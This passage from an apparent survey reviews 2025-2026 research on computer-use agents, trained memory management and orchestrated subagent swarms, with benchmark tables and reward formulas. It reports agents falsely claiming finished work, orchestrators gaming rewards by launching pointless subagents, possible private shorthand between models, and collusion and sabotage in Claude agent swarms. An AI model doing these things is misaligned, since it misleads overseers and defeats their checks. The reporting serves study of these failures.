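People can't record enough sessions or set up enough software by hand for this training, so researchers have automated both jobs. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck had one AI agent install a program, fill it with realistic data and collect screenshots as evidence that the setup worked. A second agent checked the evidence, because the first often reported success after using placeholder data or stopping at a setup screen. The process produced more than 10,000 tasks in 200 applications, from medical imaging to accounting, and the researchers could run over 400 environments at once.

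Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, generated the sessions as well. They placed real spreadsheets and presentations on virtual desktops and had the model Kimi K2.5 invent tasks for them. The model also listed conditions for each task, such as "Does Q3.xlsx exist on the Desktop?", and for part of the data a separate check rejected tasks whose conditions weren't met. Kimi K2.5 then carried out the tasks, producing 93,000 sessions.

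Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight UI-TARS model on these sessions raised its OSWorld score from 26.3 to 45.0 percent. Fine-tuning the same model on 22,500 sessions recorded by people lowered the score to between 8 and 10 percent. Jung and colleagues blame errors and a lack of variety in the recordings, most of which used only one application. Factors other than the synthetic method may have contributed to the gain. The teacher model, Kimi K2.5, is much stronger than UI-TARS, and some of the practice desktops came from OSWorld's own setup files.

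机器之心's *「假电脑」教AI用电脑，出的题连GPT-6 Astra都做不对* (2026) reports that Microsoft Research and the University of North Carolina have built a "fake computer" for training agents to use computers, with tasks that even GPT-6 Astra gets wrong.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

OSWorld's maintainers now publish results on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official ranking, and Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* collects scores from other publications. Small gaps in this table are unreliable because the benchmark version changed and step limits differ. For example, Claude first scored 14.9 percent with a limit of 15 steps and 22.0 percent with a limit of 50.

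| Date | System | Tasks completed (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the first tests | 12.2 | Xie and colleagues |
| October 2024 | Claude computer use, 50 steps | 22.0 | Qin and colleagues |
| January 2025 | UI-TARS, 50 steps | 24.6 | Qin and colleagues |
| 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, o3 version | 42.9 | *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* |
| September 2025 | UI-TARS-2 | 47.5 | *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* |
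| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3 | Wizwand |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75 | Wizwand |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0 | Yutori |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2 | Yutori |

GPT-5.4 and the later systems exceed the human baseline of 72.4 percent. Claude Fable 5 did so as a general model using only the screen, without a list of screen elements or the option to act through code. *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026) reports that the top system, from a company in Zhejiang, also leads the separate ranking for agent frameworks. Scaffolding may therefore still add a few points, though the two results don't isolate its effect.

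Longer tasks remain difficult. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a successor to OSWorld with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. According to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 led in September, passing every checkpoint in 41.7 percent of tasks. The best model tested in the spring passed 27.5 percent of the longest tasks in Gym-Anything, many of which need over 500 steps. Agents often stopped early and reported that they had finished. Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate rose from 11.5 to 14.0 percent when a second model reviewed the work and listed what remained.

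Checking the final state also shows little about where an agent goes wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4 percent on OSWorld. Failures included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal.

### Reliability across repeated runs

An agent that completes a task once may fail when it tries again. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78 percent of tasks, but all ten times on about 36 percent.

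They measure this with *pass^k*, the chance that *k* runs of a task all succeed. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the task contributes

`C(c, k) / C(n, k)`

where `C(n, k)` is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. A task that succeeds in two of three runs adds 0.67 to pass^1, the ordinary average, and nothing to pass^3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a pass^1 of 70.2 percent and a pass^3 of 61.2 percent. If every task had carried the same 70.2 percent chance, only about 35 percent would have succeeded three times running. The model thus handled most tasks either consistently well or consistently badly, and was erratic on the rest.

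Randomness in choosing tokens explains only part of the problem. Removing it made two models more reliable and a third less so. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's pass^3 to 55.7 percent. Clearer instructions helped more, as did feedback after a failed attempt:

| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Up to five retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4 | 57.6 | 63.2 |
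| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 70.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 63.4 |

*Percentage of tasks that succeeded in all three runs, from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues.*

These gains are probably larger than ordinary users could obtain, because the researchers wrote the clarified instructions with the help of the tasks' grading scripts, and the simulated user who gave feedback could also draw on the grading. Still, the improvement shows that some failures came from vague requests, and an agent could reduce those failures by asking questions. A plan drawn from the agent's earlier runs also helped GPT-5, but not Claude.

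### The end of the list of permitted actions

With structured tool calls, a developer defines what an agent can do in each application. A mail tool might have functions for reading and drafting messages but none for sending them, so the agent can't send one through that tool. AppAgent was less restrictive, but its model could still act only on elements that the program had numbered. A model that controls the mouse can click Send, or any other button on the screen. Its developers still define a short list of actions such as clicking and typing, but the list is the same for every application and rules out very little.

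This freedom lets one model work in software that nobody has prepared for it, though clicking is a slow way to do some jobs. On the English version of BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions, UI-TARS-2 answered 7.0 percent correctly using only the screen and 29.6 percent when it could also use a terminal and other tools. Developers therefore often combine screen control with other tools.

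Any restriction on particular buttons now has to come from somewhere else, such as the account's permissions or a confirmation step. `CallUser()` doesn't restrict the model, because the model decides when to use it. A virtual machine helps protect the computer it runs on whatever the model outputs, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

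## 2025 to 2026: models learn to manage their own memory

An agent that works for hundreds of steps produces more text and images than its context window can hold. UI-TARS kept only the latest few screenshots, a rule set by its developers. In 2023, MemGPT and the simulated town's memory stream used prompts, thresholds and a scoring formula to select what the model would see. In mid-2025, researchers began training models to make more of these choices.

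### Three things called memory

The word "memory" covers three different things in this work, and they differ in how much a person can see of them.

| Kind | Where the information is | What training changes | Can a person read it? | Can a person edit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context window | The full text, inside the window | How much text the model can take in and use | Yes | Yes, by changing the input |
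| Learned management of text | Notes in the window, or in files and databases outside it | What the model writes, looks up and deletes | Yes, unless the provider encrypts them | Yes, with the same exception |
| Memory in weights or hidden states | Numbers inside the model | How the model stores and uses those numbers | Not directly | Not line by line |

The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists eight methods that store experience in a model's weights or hidden states (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) and more than 30 that keep it as readable text. Most of the change so far is therefore of the second kind, in which the notes stay outside the weights and training affects what the model does with them.

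### Why a longer window was not enough

The simplest remedy is a bigger context window. Sang and colleagues cite Qwen2.5-1M, whose developers used long synthetic texts to train it to accept a million tokens. But a standard model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Models also tend to overlook facts buried in a long input.

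In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) hid the passages needed to answer HotpotQA questions among unrelated Wikipedia articles and varied the total length of the text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three systems, all built on Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion weights.

| Length in tokens | Million-token window | Search for the eight closest passages | MemAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
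| 7,000 | 60.2 | 78.1 | 80.5 |
| 112,000 | 50.0 | 76.6 | 81.3 |
| 448,000 | 8.6 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| 896,000 | 0.0 | 74.2 | 75.8 |
| 3.5 million | Too long | 64.8 | 71.1 |

The model with the million-token window got nothing right at 896,000 tokens, even though the text fit in the window. Newer and larger models may use long windows better.

### A note that the model rewrites

MemAgent never sees more than about 8,000 tokens at a time. It works through a document as follows:

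1. The program gives the model the question, the next 5,000 tokens of the document and a note of at most 1,024 tokens.
2. The model writes a new note, which replaces the old one completely.
3. The program discards the chunk and moves to the next.
4. After the last chunk, the model answers from the question and the final note alone.

A document of 3.5 million tokens takes about 700 rewrites of the note. The program sets the note's size and when the model rewrites it, so the model has learned to decide only what the note contains.

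MemAgent's 20-point lead over the long-window model at 7,000 tokens can't come from better memory for long texts, because that document is short. Only MemAgent had trained on questions of this type. The better evidence for its memory is that it lost only about 9 points as the text grew 500 times longer, although it had never trained on more than 60,000 tokens. Scores for the same procedure without reinforcement learning fell substantially, so the training mattered as well as the procedure. Ordinary search also held up well and was slightly ahead at 224,000 tokens. It suits these questions because the relevant passages usually resemble the question.

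### How a final answer trains an early note

The model gets an outcome reward for its final answer and no score for its notes. Yu and colleagues use a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation:

`A_i = R_i − mean(R)`

They apply the result to every note in the attempt as well as to the answer. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a question whose key fact appears in the second chunk. In eight attempts the note keeps the fact, and four of those end in a correct answer. In the other eight the note drops it, and all of them fail. The mean reward is 4/16, or 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failed one −0.25. The notes that kept the fact then average

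`(4 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25) / 8 = +0.25`

and the notes that dropped it average −0.25. Training makes keeping such facts more likely, even though nobody labelled the second note as good and half the notes that kept the fact received a negative score. The signal is noisy, and it takes many attempts to emerge.

Deleting text also complicates reinforcement learning, which has to recompute how likely the model was to write each token given what it could see at the time. An agent that deletes text leaves no single continuous transcript to compute this from. MemAgent therefore treats each rewrite of the memory as a separate short conversation, and all of these conversations share the final score.

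### An example of a lost fact

Yu and colleagues publish the notes from several attempts. One question was where the company that had employed the singer Sachin Warrier as a software engineer is headquartered. The answer is Mumbai.

| Step | New text | What happens to the note |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Nothing about Warrier | It already lists the headquarters of many unrelated companies. |
| 289 | Tata Consultancy Services is based in Mumbai | The model records this at the top. |
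| 290 | Nothing relevant | The model moves the entry to the end, where the size limit cuts it off before "Mumbai". |
| 317 | Nothing relevant | The model shortens the note and attaches another company's headquarters, Faridabad, to Tata. |
| 433 | Warrier worked for Tata Consultancy Services | The model combines the two entries and concludes that the answer is Faridabad. |

Every version of this note is in plain English. A person who read only the last version would see no sign of an error and would have to go back more than 100 steps to find where it went wrong. But anyone who knew the right city could have corrected the note by changing one word, and because the model answers from the note alone, that would very probably have changed the answer.

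A failure that is harder to avoid with this design is discarding a fact before its relevance is clear. When asked for the younger brother of an episode's guest star, the model read that Brian Doyle-Murray is Bill Murray's older brother, but dropped the fact because it had not yet found the guest stars' names. It found them 72 steps later and could not go back to what it had read.

The 2023 case for readable agents depended on agents carrying information forward only as text in ordinary language. MemAgent's notes are in ordinary language, though the reward doesn't require it. The same model writes and reads the notes, so training could in principle produce a shorthand that only this model can read. A small KL penalty discourages this by keeping the model's writing close to its original style.

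### Learning what to delete

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) combined notes and reasoning in a single text. At each turn, their 7-billion-parameter model writes an "internal state" that covers what it has learned and what to do next, followed by a search query or an answer. The program then deletes the older material. The reward again depends only on the answers, but the model can't succeed without useful facts, so it learns to keep them.

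Zhou and colleagues trained MEM1 on tasks that combined two questions and tested it on tasks that combined up to 16. On the 16-question tasks, it got an average of 1.97 questions exactly right, compared with 0.57 for a 14-billion-parameter model that kept its whole history. MEM1 still failed on about 14 of the 16 questions. At its peak, it needed 27 percent as much context as the other model. The program still reminded MEM1 how many turns were left.

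Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory as Action*, let the model choose the moment as well. Their system, MemAct, numbers each past action together with its result. Besides searching, the model can issue a command that lists the numbers to delete and supplies a note to put in their place:

`new context = old records − deleted records + note`

For example, if records 1 and 3 are searches that found nothing useful, the model can replace both with one sentence about what they ruled out and leave record 2 unchanged.

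Existing models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 ignored the clean-up command, used it repeatedly, or lost track of the task afterwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-V3.1 produce examples with a program that suggested a clean-up once the context passed 8,000 tokens and required one after 16,000. They kept the successful attempts, removed the reminders, and fine-tuned smaller models on the edited text. The trained models cleaned up without reminders, so the decision about when to do it had moved from the scaffold into the weights.

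Reinforcement learning followed. A correct result earned +1, exceeding 20,000 tokens or 40 steps incurred a penalty of 0.1, and any other result earned 0. The algorithm split each attempt at every deletion, so an attempt with three deletions became four pieces. Each piece started from the context as it stood at that point and received the score of the whole attempt.

| 14-billion-parameter model | Average, 2 to 8 questions (%) | 8 questions (%) | Tokens per task |
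|---|---|---|---|
| Search training, no deletion | 51.4 | 39.3 | 193,000 |
| MemAct, fine-tuned on examples only | 55.3 | 49.3 | 94,000 |
| MemAct, after reinforcement learning | 59.1 | 54.3 | 82,000 |
| MemAct, deleting every five turns | 58.2 | 51.6 | 70,000 |

*Share of questions answered correctly, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The model had trained on at most three questions at once, so the result for eight shows that the skill carried over to longer tasks. The last row weakens the case for letting the model choose when to manage its memory. A fixed schedule lowered the average score by less than one point and used fewer tokens, though it did worse on the longest tasks. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning what to keep and what to remove.

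The two model sizes also learned to delete records differently. The 7-billion-parameter model usually removed about six at a time. The 14-billion-parameter model removed about two at a time while researching a question and about six after finishing one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that deletion is permanent in their system and that a model may remove something it later needs. A log kept by the scaffold would let a person read the deleted records, but the model could no longer use them.

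### Keeping facts between conversations

These systems keep notes for the length of one task. An assistant that talks to the same person for months needs a lasting store of information that it keeps accurate as facts change. In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to maintain a database of short sentences. For each new piece of information, a program finds related entries and the model chooses whether to add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing.

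In one simplified example, a user mentions adopting a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. An untrained model treats the second statement as a contradiction, so it deletes the entry about Buddy and adds one about Scout. The trained model updates the existing entry to record both dogs.

To score an operation, the researchers apply it to the database and give the result to a second model, which answers a question about the conversation. The first model is rewarded if that answer exactly matches the correct one. The second model's weights stay fixed during this stage, so it can't learn a private code from the first. This encourages the first model to keep writing sentences that other models and people can understand.

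The researchers also trained the second model to pick out the relevant entries from 60 candidates. Trained on only 152 questions, an 8-billion-parameter version answered 62.7 percent of test questions correctly, as judged by another model. Mem0, which manages a similar database through prompts, reached 45.7 percent. Much of this gain did not need reinforcement learning, since fine-tuning on examples from GPT-5 gave 58.8 percent. The conversations averaged 26,000 tokens, which many current models could read whole, so the test mainly measures whether a system keeps accurate records.

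### Memory files and compaction in products

On 29 September 2025, Anthropic released two memory features alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Context editing* clears old tool results as the window fills up, and the *memory tool* lets the model keep files from one conversation to the next. According to Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, context editing alone improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29 percent, and the two features together improved it by 39 percent. Anthropic did not publish the underlying scores.

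The model can ask to view, create, change, rename or delete memory files, but the developer's software holds the files and carries out the requests. A developer can therefore read a note such as "Acme Corp prefers email follow-ups", correct it or refuse to save it. Anthropic's *Memory tool* shows that part of the behaviour still comes from a prompt. Whenever a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic's system adds an instruction to look at the memory files before doing anything else, and to assume that the context window could be reset at any moment. Claude chooses what to write, but that doesn't show how reliably it would check its files without the instruction.

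OpenAI's approach was *compaction*, which replaces a long working history with a shorter one. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (19 November 2025) introduced a coding model that was the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". When a session nears the context limit, the model compacts its history and continues in a fresh window, as many times as the task requires. OpenAI had seen it work on a single task for more than 24 hours.

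The announcement doesn't explain how the training worked. The model scored 77.9 percent on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7 percent for its predecessor, but it also used a higher reasoning setting, so the gain can't be credited to compaction. The statement still matters because scaffolds used to assign summarising to models that hadn't particularly practised it. A model trained across several context windows can learn which details its later work will need, much as MemAgent does with its notes.

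By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both offer compaction to outside developers, and the surrounding program usually still determines when it happens. OpenAI's guide, whose examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, has the developer choose a token threshold. AWS's *Compaction*, which covers Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, gives a default threshold of 150,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* adds options to keep the last few turns word for word or to prepare the summary while work continues. Scaffolds can also perform compaction entirely on their own. Test software from the UK government's AI Security Institute starts compaction by default when the context window is 90 percent full. It first warns the model to save what it needs, much as MemGPT did in 2023.

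Claude's summary comes back as readable text, and developers can replace the prompt that produces it. OpenAI instead returns an encrypted item that its guide describes as "not intended to be human-interpretable". The guide also calls the item a summary, which suggests that it contains ordinary language, but developers cannot check.

### Memory in weights and hidden states

Some researchers want models to absorb new information directly, without written notes. Yang and colleagues distinguish two approaches. *Latent memory* stores a compressed version of past text as hidden states, without changing the weights. *Parametric memory* stores information in the weights of a special memory module, which can change while the model is in use.

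MemoryLLM is an early example of the parametric kind. Each layer has a fixed-size pool of memory tokens, which are lists of numbers that do not correspond to words. The model updates these pools as it processes new text, so it can still use that text after it has left the window. A successor, M+, adds a second, slower store and trains a retriever to fetch from it. Titans contains a small network that keeps learning during use and changes its weights more when the incoming text is surprising.

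This avoids rereading notes, but it has practical drawbacks. Yu and colleagues say that compression methods of this broad type, in which they include Titans, often do poorly on texts longer than those in training. The added parts also interfere with the standard way of running a model, whereas MemAgent's notes work with an ordinary model. A fixed pool also has limited room, so new information eventually displaces or blurs the old.

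Correcting such a memory is also much harder. If a user asks an assistant to forget an address, a developer can find and delete the line in a memory file, but a pool of numbers has no such line. The developer could question the model to find out what it remembers, or restore a copy of the pool saved before the user gave the address, but restoring the copy would also erase everything the model had learned since.

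## 2025 to 2026: models are trained to divide tasks and run subagents

An agent can hand part of a long task to another run of a model instead of deleting old text to make room. The run that hands out the work is called the *orchestrator*, and the runs that receive it are called *subagents*. Each subagent starts with a fresh context window and sends back only its result. In early systems, people decided in advance which agents to use and what each would do. More recently, researchers have trained models to make these decisions, so starting a subagent is an action the model can choose, like running a search.

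### Teams that people designed

MetaGPT, from 2023, organised its agents like a software company, with a product manager, an architect and other roles that passed work along a preset route. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such workflows are too rigid for open-ended tasks. It makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, whose subagents are usually specialists configured by hand, on the grounds that no fixed set covers every subtask.

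Their own orchestrator can take two actions, delegate or finish. To delegate, it fills in four fields: an instruction, the context the subagent will see, the tools the subagent may use and the model that will run it. If a user asked which of two stadiums drew the larger crowd, the orchestrator could create one subagent per stadium, each with a search tool and a cheap model.

This worked well without any training. With Gemini 3 Flash, the system solved 80.0 percent of GAIA's practical questions on the first attempt, compared with 66.1 percent for the best other scaffold tested with the same model. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning an orchestrator on expert examples of delegation raised its GAIA score by 11.51 percentage points. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving a capable model the option to delegate.

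*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) added reinforcement learning. Its orchestrator has only 4 billion weights and can call up to four agents or tools at once. The reward has terms for a correct answer, the right format, variety and efficiency. Half of the variety term depends on whether the average number of simultaneous calls passes a threshold, so calls that contribute nothing can still raise the reward. The efficiency term counteracts this by falling when an attempt gets too long or too expensive.

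### Kimi K2.5 and its frozen subagents

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026 with a mode called Agent Swarm. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, calls it the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer subagents in their coding products, but as of May 2026 neither had disclosed whether it trained models to coordinate them.

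Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the method *Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (PARL). Training changes only the orchestrator's weights. The subagents run on a saved earlier version of the model, and the algorithm treats their outputs as observations, much as Search-R1's training treated passages from Wikipedia. Moonshot froze the subagents because it is hard to judge each agent's work from a single score for the whole team, since the final answer can be right despite a subagent's mistake or wrong even when almost every agent did well. Training all the agents together also risks instability.

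The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

`r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf`

`r_perf` scores the final result. If that were the only reward, the orchestrator might learn to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls *serial collapse*, so `r_parallel` rewards it for starting subagents. But the orchestrator can then earn that reward by launching many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. Moonshot calls this *spurious parallelism* and uses `r_finish` to reward completed subtasks. λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only `r_perf` by the end.

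The training prompts never tell the model to work in parallel. Instead, they set tasks such as downloading many files or reading very long documents, which a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits. Moonshot measures time in *critical steps*:

`critical steps = Σ (S_main + max S_sub)`, summed over all stages

At each stage, `S_main` is the number of steps the orchestrator takes, usually one, and `max S_sub` is the number the slowest subagent takes. Suppose the task is to research six companies, at ten steps each, and then write a table in one step.

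| Division of the work | Calculation | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| No subagents | 60 + 1 | 61 |
| Six subagents, one after another | 6 × (1 + 10) + 1 | 67 |
| Two at once, one with five companies and one with the sixth | 1 + 50 + 1 | 52 |
| Six at once, one company each | 1 + 10 + 1 | 12 |
| Six at once, plus 20 with trivial subtasks | 1 + 10 + 1 | 12 |

The 20 extra subagents save no time, so under this measure the orchestrator gains nothing by launching them.

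On BrowseComp, the set of difficult research questions, K2.5 answered 60.6 percent correctly as a single agent and 78.4 percent as a swarm. On WideSearch, where agents collect many facts from the web, using a swarm raised its score from 72.7 to 79.0 and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. Much of the BrowseComp gain seems to come from having more room in memory, since a single agent that discarded its history when its context grew too long scored 74.9 percent, 3.5 points below the swarm.

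According to Kimi's launch announcement, the swarm can run up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, with no roles or workflow set in advance. Kimi raised these limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for K2.6, which followed in the spring. In one demonstration, K2.6 started 100 subagents to match a user's CV with 100 jobs in California and produced a separate résumé for each job. It can also coordinate agents that run on other companies' models, and reassign a subtask when an agent stalls. On BrowseComp, the K2.6 swarm still only narrowly beat the single agent that discards its history, by 86.3 percent to 83.2 percent.

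The surrounding program still enforces limits. In the BrowseComp tests of K2.5, it allowed the orchestrator 15 steps and each subagent 100.

### Recursive Agent Optimization

K2.5's training covers one level of subagents and does not update their weights. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. The same weights run every agent in a tree. The root agent receives the user's task and can start child agents, which can start their own, and training updates the shared weights using every agent's attempts.

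The model works by writing Python code, and it starts a subagent by calling `launch_subagent` with a goal. It can run subagents one at a time or in parallel, and it can use one subagent's result in the instructions for the next. The program limits the depth of the tree of agents and the number of steps each agent may take.

Every agent, or *node*, in the tree receives its own reward:

`R = s + λ × (average s of the node's children)`

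Here `s` scores, from 0 to 1, how well an agent completed its own task, and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. An agent with no children gets no bonus. If λ is 0.4 and two of an agent's three children succeed, the bonus is 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27. The agent's reward is then 1.27 if it completes its own task and 0.27 if it fails.

The bonus uses the children's average success rate, so ten successful children earn the same bonus as one. A count of successes would be easy to exploit, because an agent could earn a bonus of 4.0 by giving ten children trivial subtasks. When Gandhi and colleagues tried a count, the model launched more and more subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks until its overall success rate collapsed after step 40. This failure and Kimi's spurious parallelism are both cases of reward misspecification, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had hoped to avoid by writing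 an agent's goals in English.

The researchers used the bonus in only one of their three test settings, with λ set to 0.4. They set λ to zero in the other two, where the untrained model already delegated enough to learn from.

### Comparing agents within a tree

GRPO compares several answers to the same question. That doesn't work for subagents, because each attempt at the main task produces different subtasks. Gandhi and colleagues instead run several trees on the same main task and compare every agent in a tree with the roots of the other trees:

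`A = R − b`

where `b` is the average reward of those other roots. Take four trees whose roots earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, with λ set to zero. For the first tree, `b` is (1 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 0.33. A subagent in that tree that completes its subtask has an advantage of +0.67, and one that fails has −0.33, even though the tree as a whole succeeded. An easy subtask and a hard one share the same baseline, which makes the signal noisier but does not bias it.

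The lower levels of a tree can also contain far more agents than the top, and would then dominate the training. Each agent at depth *d* therefore gets a weight:

`w_d = N / ((D + 1) × N_d)`

where N is the number of agents in the batch, `N_d` is the number at that depth, and D is the greatest depth, counting the root as zero. With 10 roots, 30 children and 160 grandchildren, the weights are 6.67, 2.22 and 0.42. Each level then has the same total weight. Unweighted, the grandchildren would account for 80 percent of the total.

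Gandhi and colleagues tested both choices in a crafting game. The full method solved 89 percent of the tasks. Removing the depth weights lowered this to 75 percent, and giving every subagent the root's score instead of its own lowered it to 79 percent. Making both changes lowered it to 61 percent.

### Results in three settings

The researchers also trained a single agent with reinforcement learning in each setting for comparison.

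| Setting | Single agent | Recursive agent | Recursive agent's speed on tasks both solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, 8,000-token window | 24% | 95% | 1.4 times slower |
| TextCraft-Synth, large window | 73% | 96% | 1.8 times faster |
| Oolong-Real | 20.3 | 32.0 | 14 times slower |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% | 18 times slower |

*Oolong-Real scores are averages out of 100 that include partial credit. Its timing covers tasks on which both agents scored above zero.*

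In the crafting game TextCraft-Synth, an agent makes an item from a recipe, but may first have to make the ingredients, and their ingredients in turn. The model trained on items four to six levels deep. On items seven to nine levels deep, the recursive agent succeeded 88 percent of the time and the single agent 20 percent. The single agent's context window was large enough for every task, so more memory can't explain the difference. In testing, the model also built trees of subagents up to ten levels deep, although training had capped them at six.

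The questions in Oolong-Real are about transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games that were too long for the context window used in training. The single agent learned to search the text for matching words, which was fast but often wrong. The recursive agent learned to split the transcript into pieces and have subagents read them. Between training steps 40 and 80, it instead printed the whole transcript into its own context window and ran out of space, then went back to splitting it.

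DeepDive consists of web research questions in which each search depends on the answer to the last, so only 1.6 percent of subagents ran in parallel, compared with 83.9 percent in the crafting game. The test had 50 questions, of which the recursive agent answered 20 correctly and the single agent 12. On questions that both solved, the recursive agent took about 121 steps and the single agent about 5. The comparison doesn't hold the amount of computing equal, so some of the recursive agent's lead may come from doing much more work.

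After training, the depth of the subagent trees varied with the task. Successful attempts on Oolong-Real nearly always used one layer of subagents, while trees in the crafting game grew deeper as the recipes did. The models had learned when to delegate, though the scaffold still supplied the function for doing it. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that developers should train models to use scaffolds, instead of only building scaffolds around finished models. They trained a separate model for each setting, mostly on tasks whose parts resemble the whole, so their results don't show whether a model can learn to delegate in general.

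### SwarmBench and the limits of parallel work

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight kinds, including downloading files, diagnosing software failures and writing survey articles. To test only coordination, it barred the orchestrator from using tools or answering alone, hid part of the task from it, and gave every orchestrator the same pool of models to use as subagents.

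GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. Kimi K2.5 averaged 32.8. The best model from the subagent pool scored 24.4 when it worked alone.

K2.5's score is low for a model trained as an orchestrator. It kept more subagents running at once than any other model, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time while running fewer. On the questions taken from WideSearch, K2.5 scored 12.1, compared with 38.7 for GPT-5.4. Perhaps K2.5 learned to delegate to earlier versions of itself, within Moonshot's own scaffold, and the skill carries over poorly to unfamiliar subagents and stricter rules. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

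Across models, combining the subagents' results was harder than dividing the task or assigning the parts. Adding written lessons from earlier runs to the orchestrator's prompt improved performance on several tasks, so some of the knowledge needed to coordinate subagents can stay in text that people can read and edit.

Deciding when to stop has received less attention in training. Zhang found reinforcement learning methods for starting and choosing subagents, communicating with them and combining their work, but none aimed explicitly at stopping. A reward for the final result can still indirectly influence when an orchestrator stops.

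### Anthropic's large teams

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of agents running an internal research model. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model then reproduced a formal proof of the theorem. The agents used general tools and a shared database, with several layers of safety controls. A formal proof suits a large team because software can check every step and catch an agent's mistakes. Most work that companies might give to a team of agents has no such check.

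Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a defined request and a defined reply, and do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. In experiments with swarms of Claude agents, the company found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. The orchestrators that Moonshot and Gandhi's team trained mostly use subagents as tools, so their success is little evidence of how the same models would behave among equals.

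### Who writes the subgoals

BabyAGI's model wrote its own subtasks in 2023, but they were kept in one list that a person could follow. In a swarm, the user writes one goal, and the orchestrator may write 100 instructions from it. In a recursive tree, the subagents also write instructions for subagents of their own. These instructions can be ordinary text, but an operator can check them only if the product displays them.

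Training can also reward a subagent for work that doesn't serve the user's goal. Gandhi and colleagues' method rewards a subagent for completing the subtask its parent wrote. If that subtask was pointless or harmful, the agents above may receive lower rewards, but the subagent can still receive the full reward. This trains the model to carry out delegated instructions well, but gives it no direct incentive to check whether they serve the user.

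The two training methods also create different incentives for how instructions are worded. Kimi's subagents are frozen, so the orchestrator has to write instructions that an earlier model can follow. In a recursive tree, a child may return any Python object, and the same model writes and reads the messages, as with MemAgent's notes, so a private shorthand could develop. An outside judge makes this less likely. On Oolong-Real and DeepDive, GPT-5-mini scored the subagents, which it could do reliably only if it could interpret their subtasks.

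### How responsibility thins out

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams did better on business goals but were less aligned.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one experiment, they had agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. A manager agent divided the job into eight modules and gave each to a different coder agent. The coder agents could not message each other. A single agent did the same job for comparison. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

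The researchers gave the agents two conflicting goals to measure which one they favored. The program should catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases, and the average cost should stay at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so the safety goal requires treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The budget allows at most 14 treatments, which could catch no more than half the cases.

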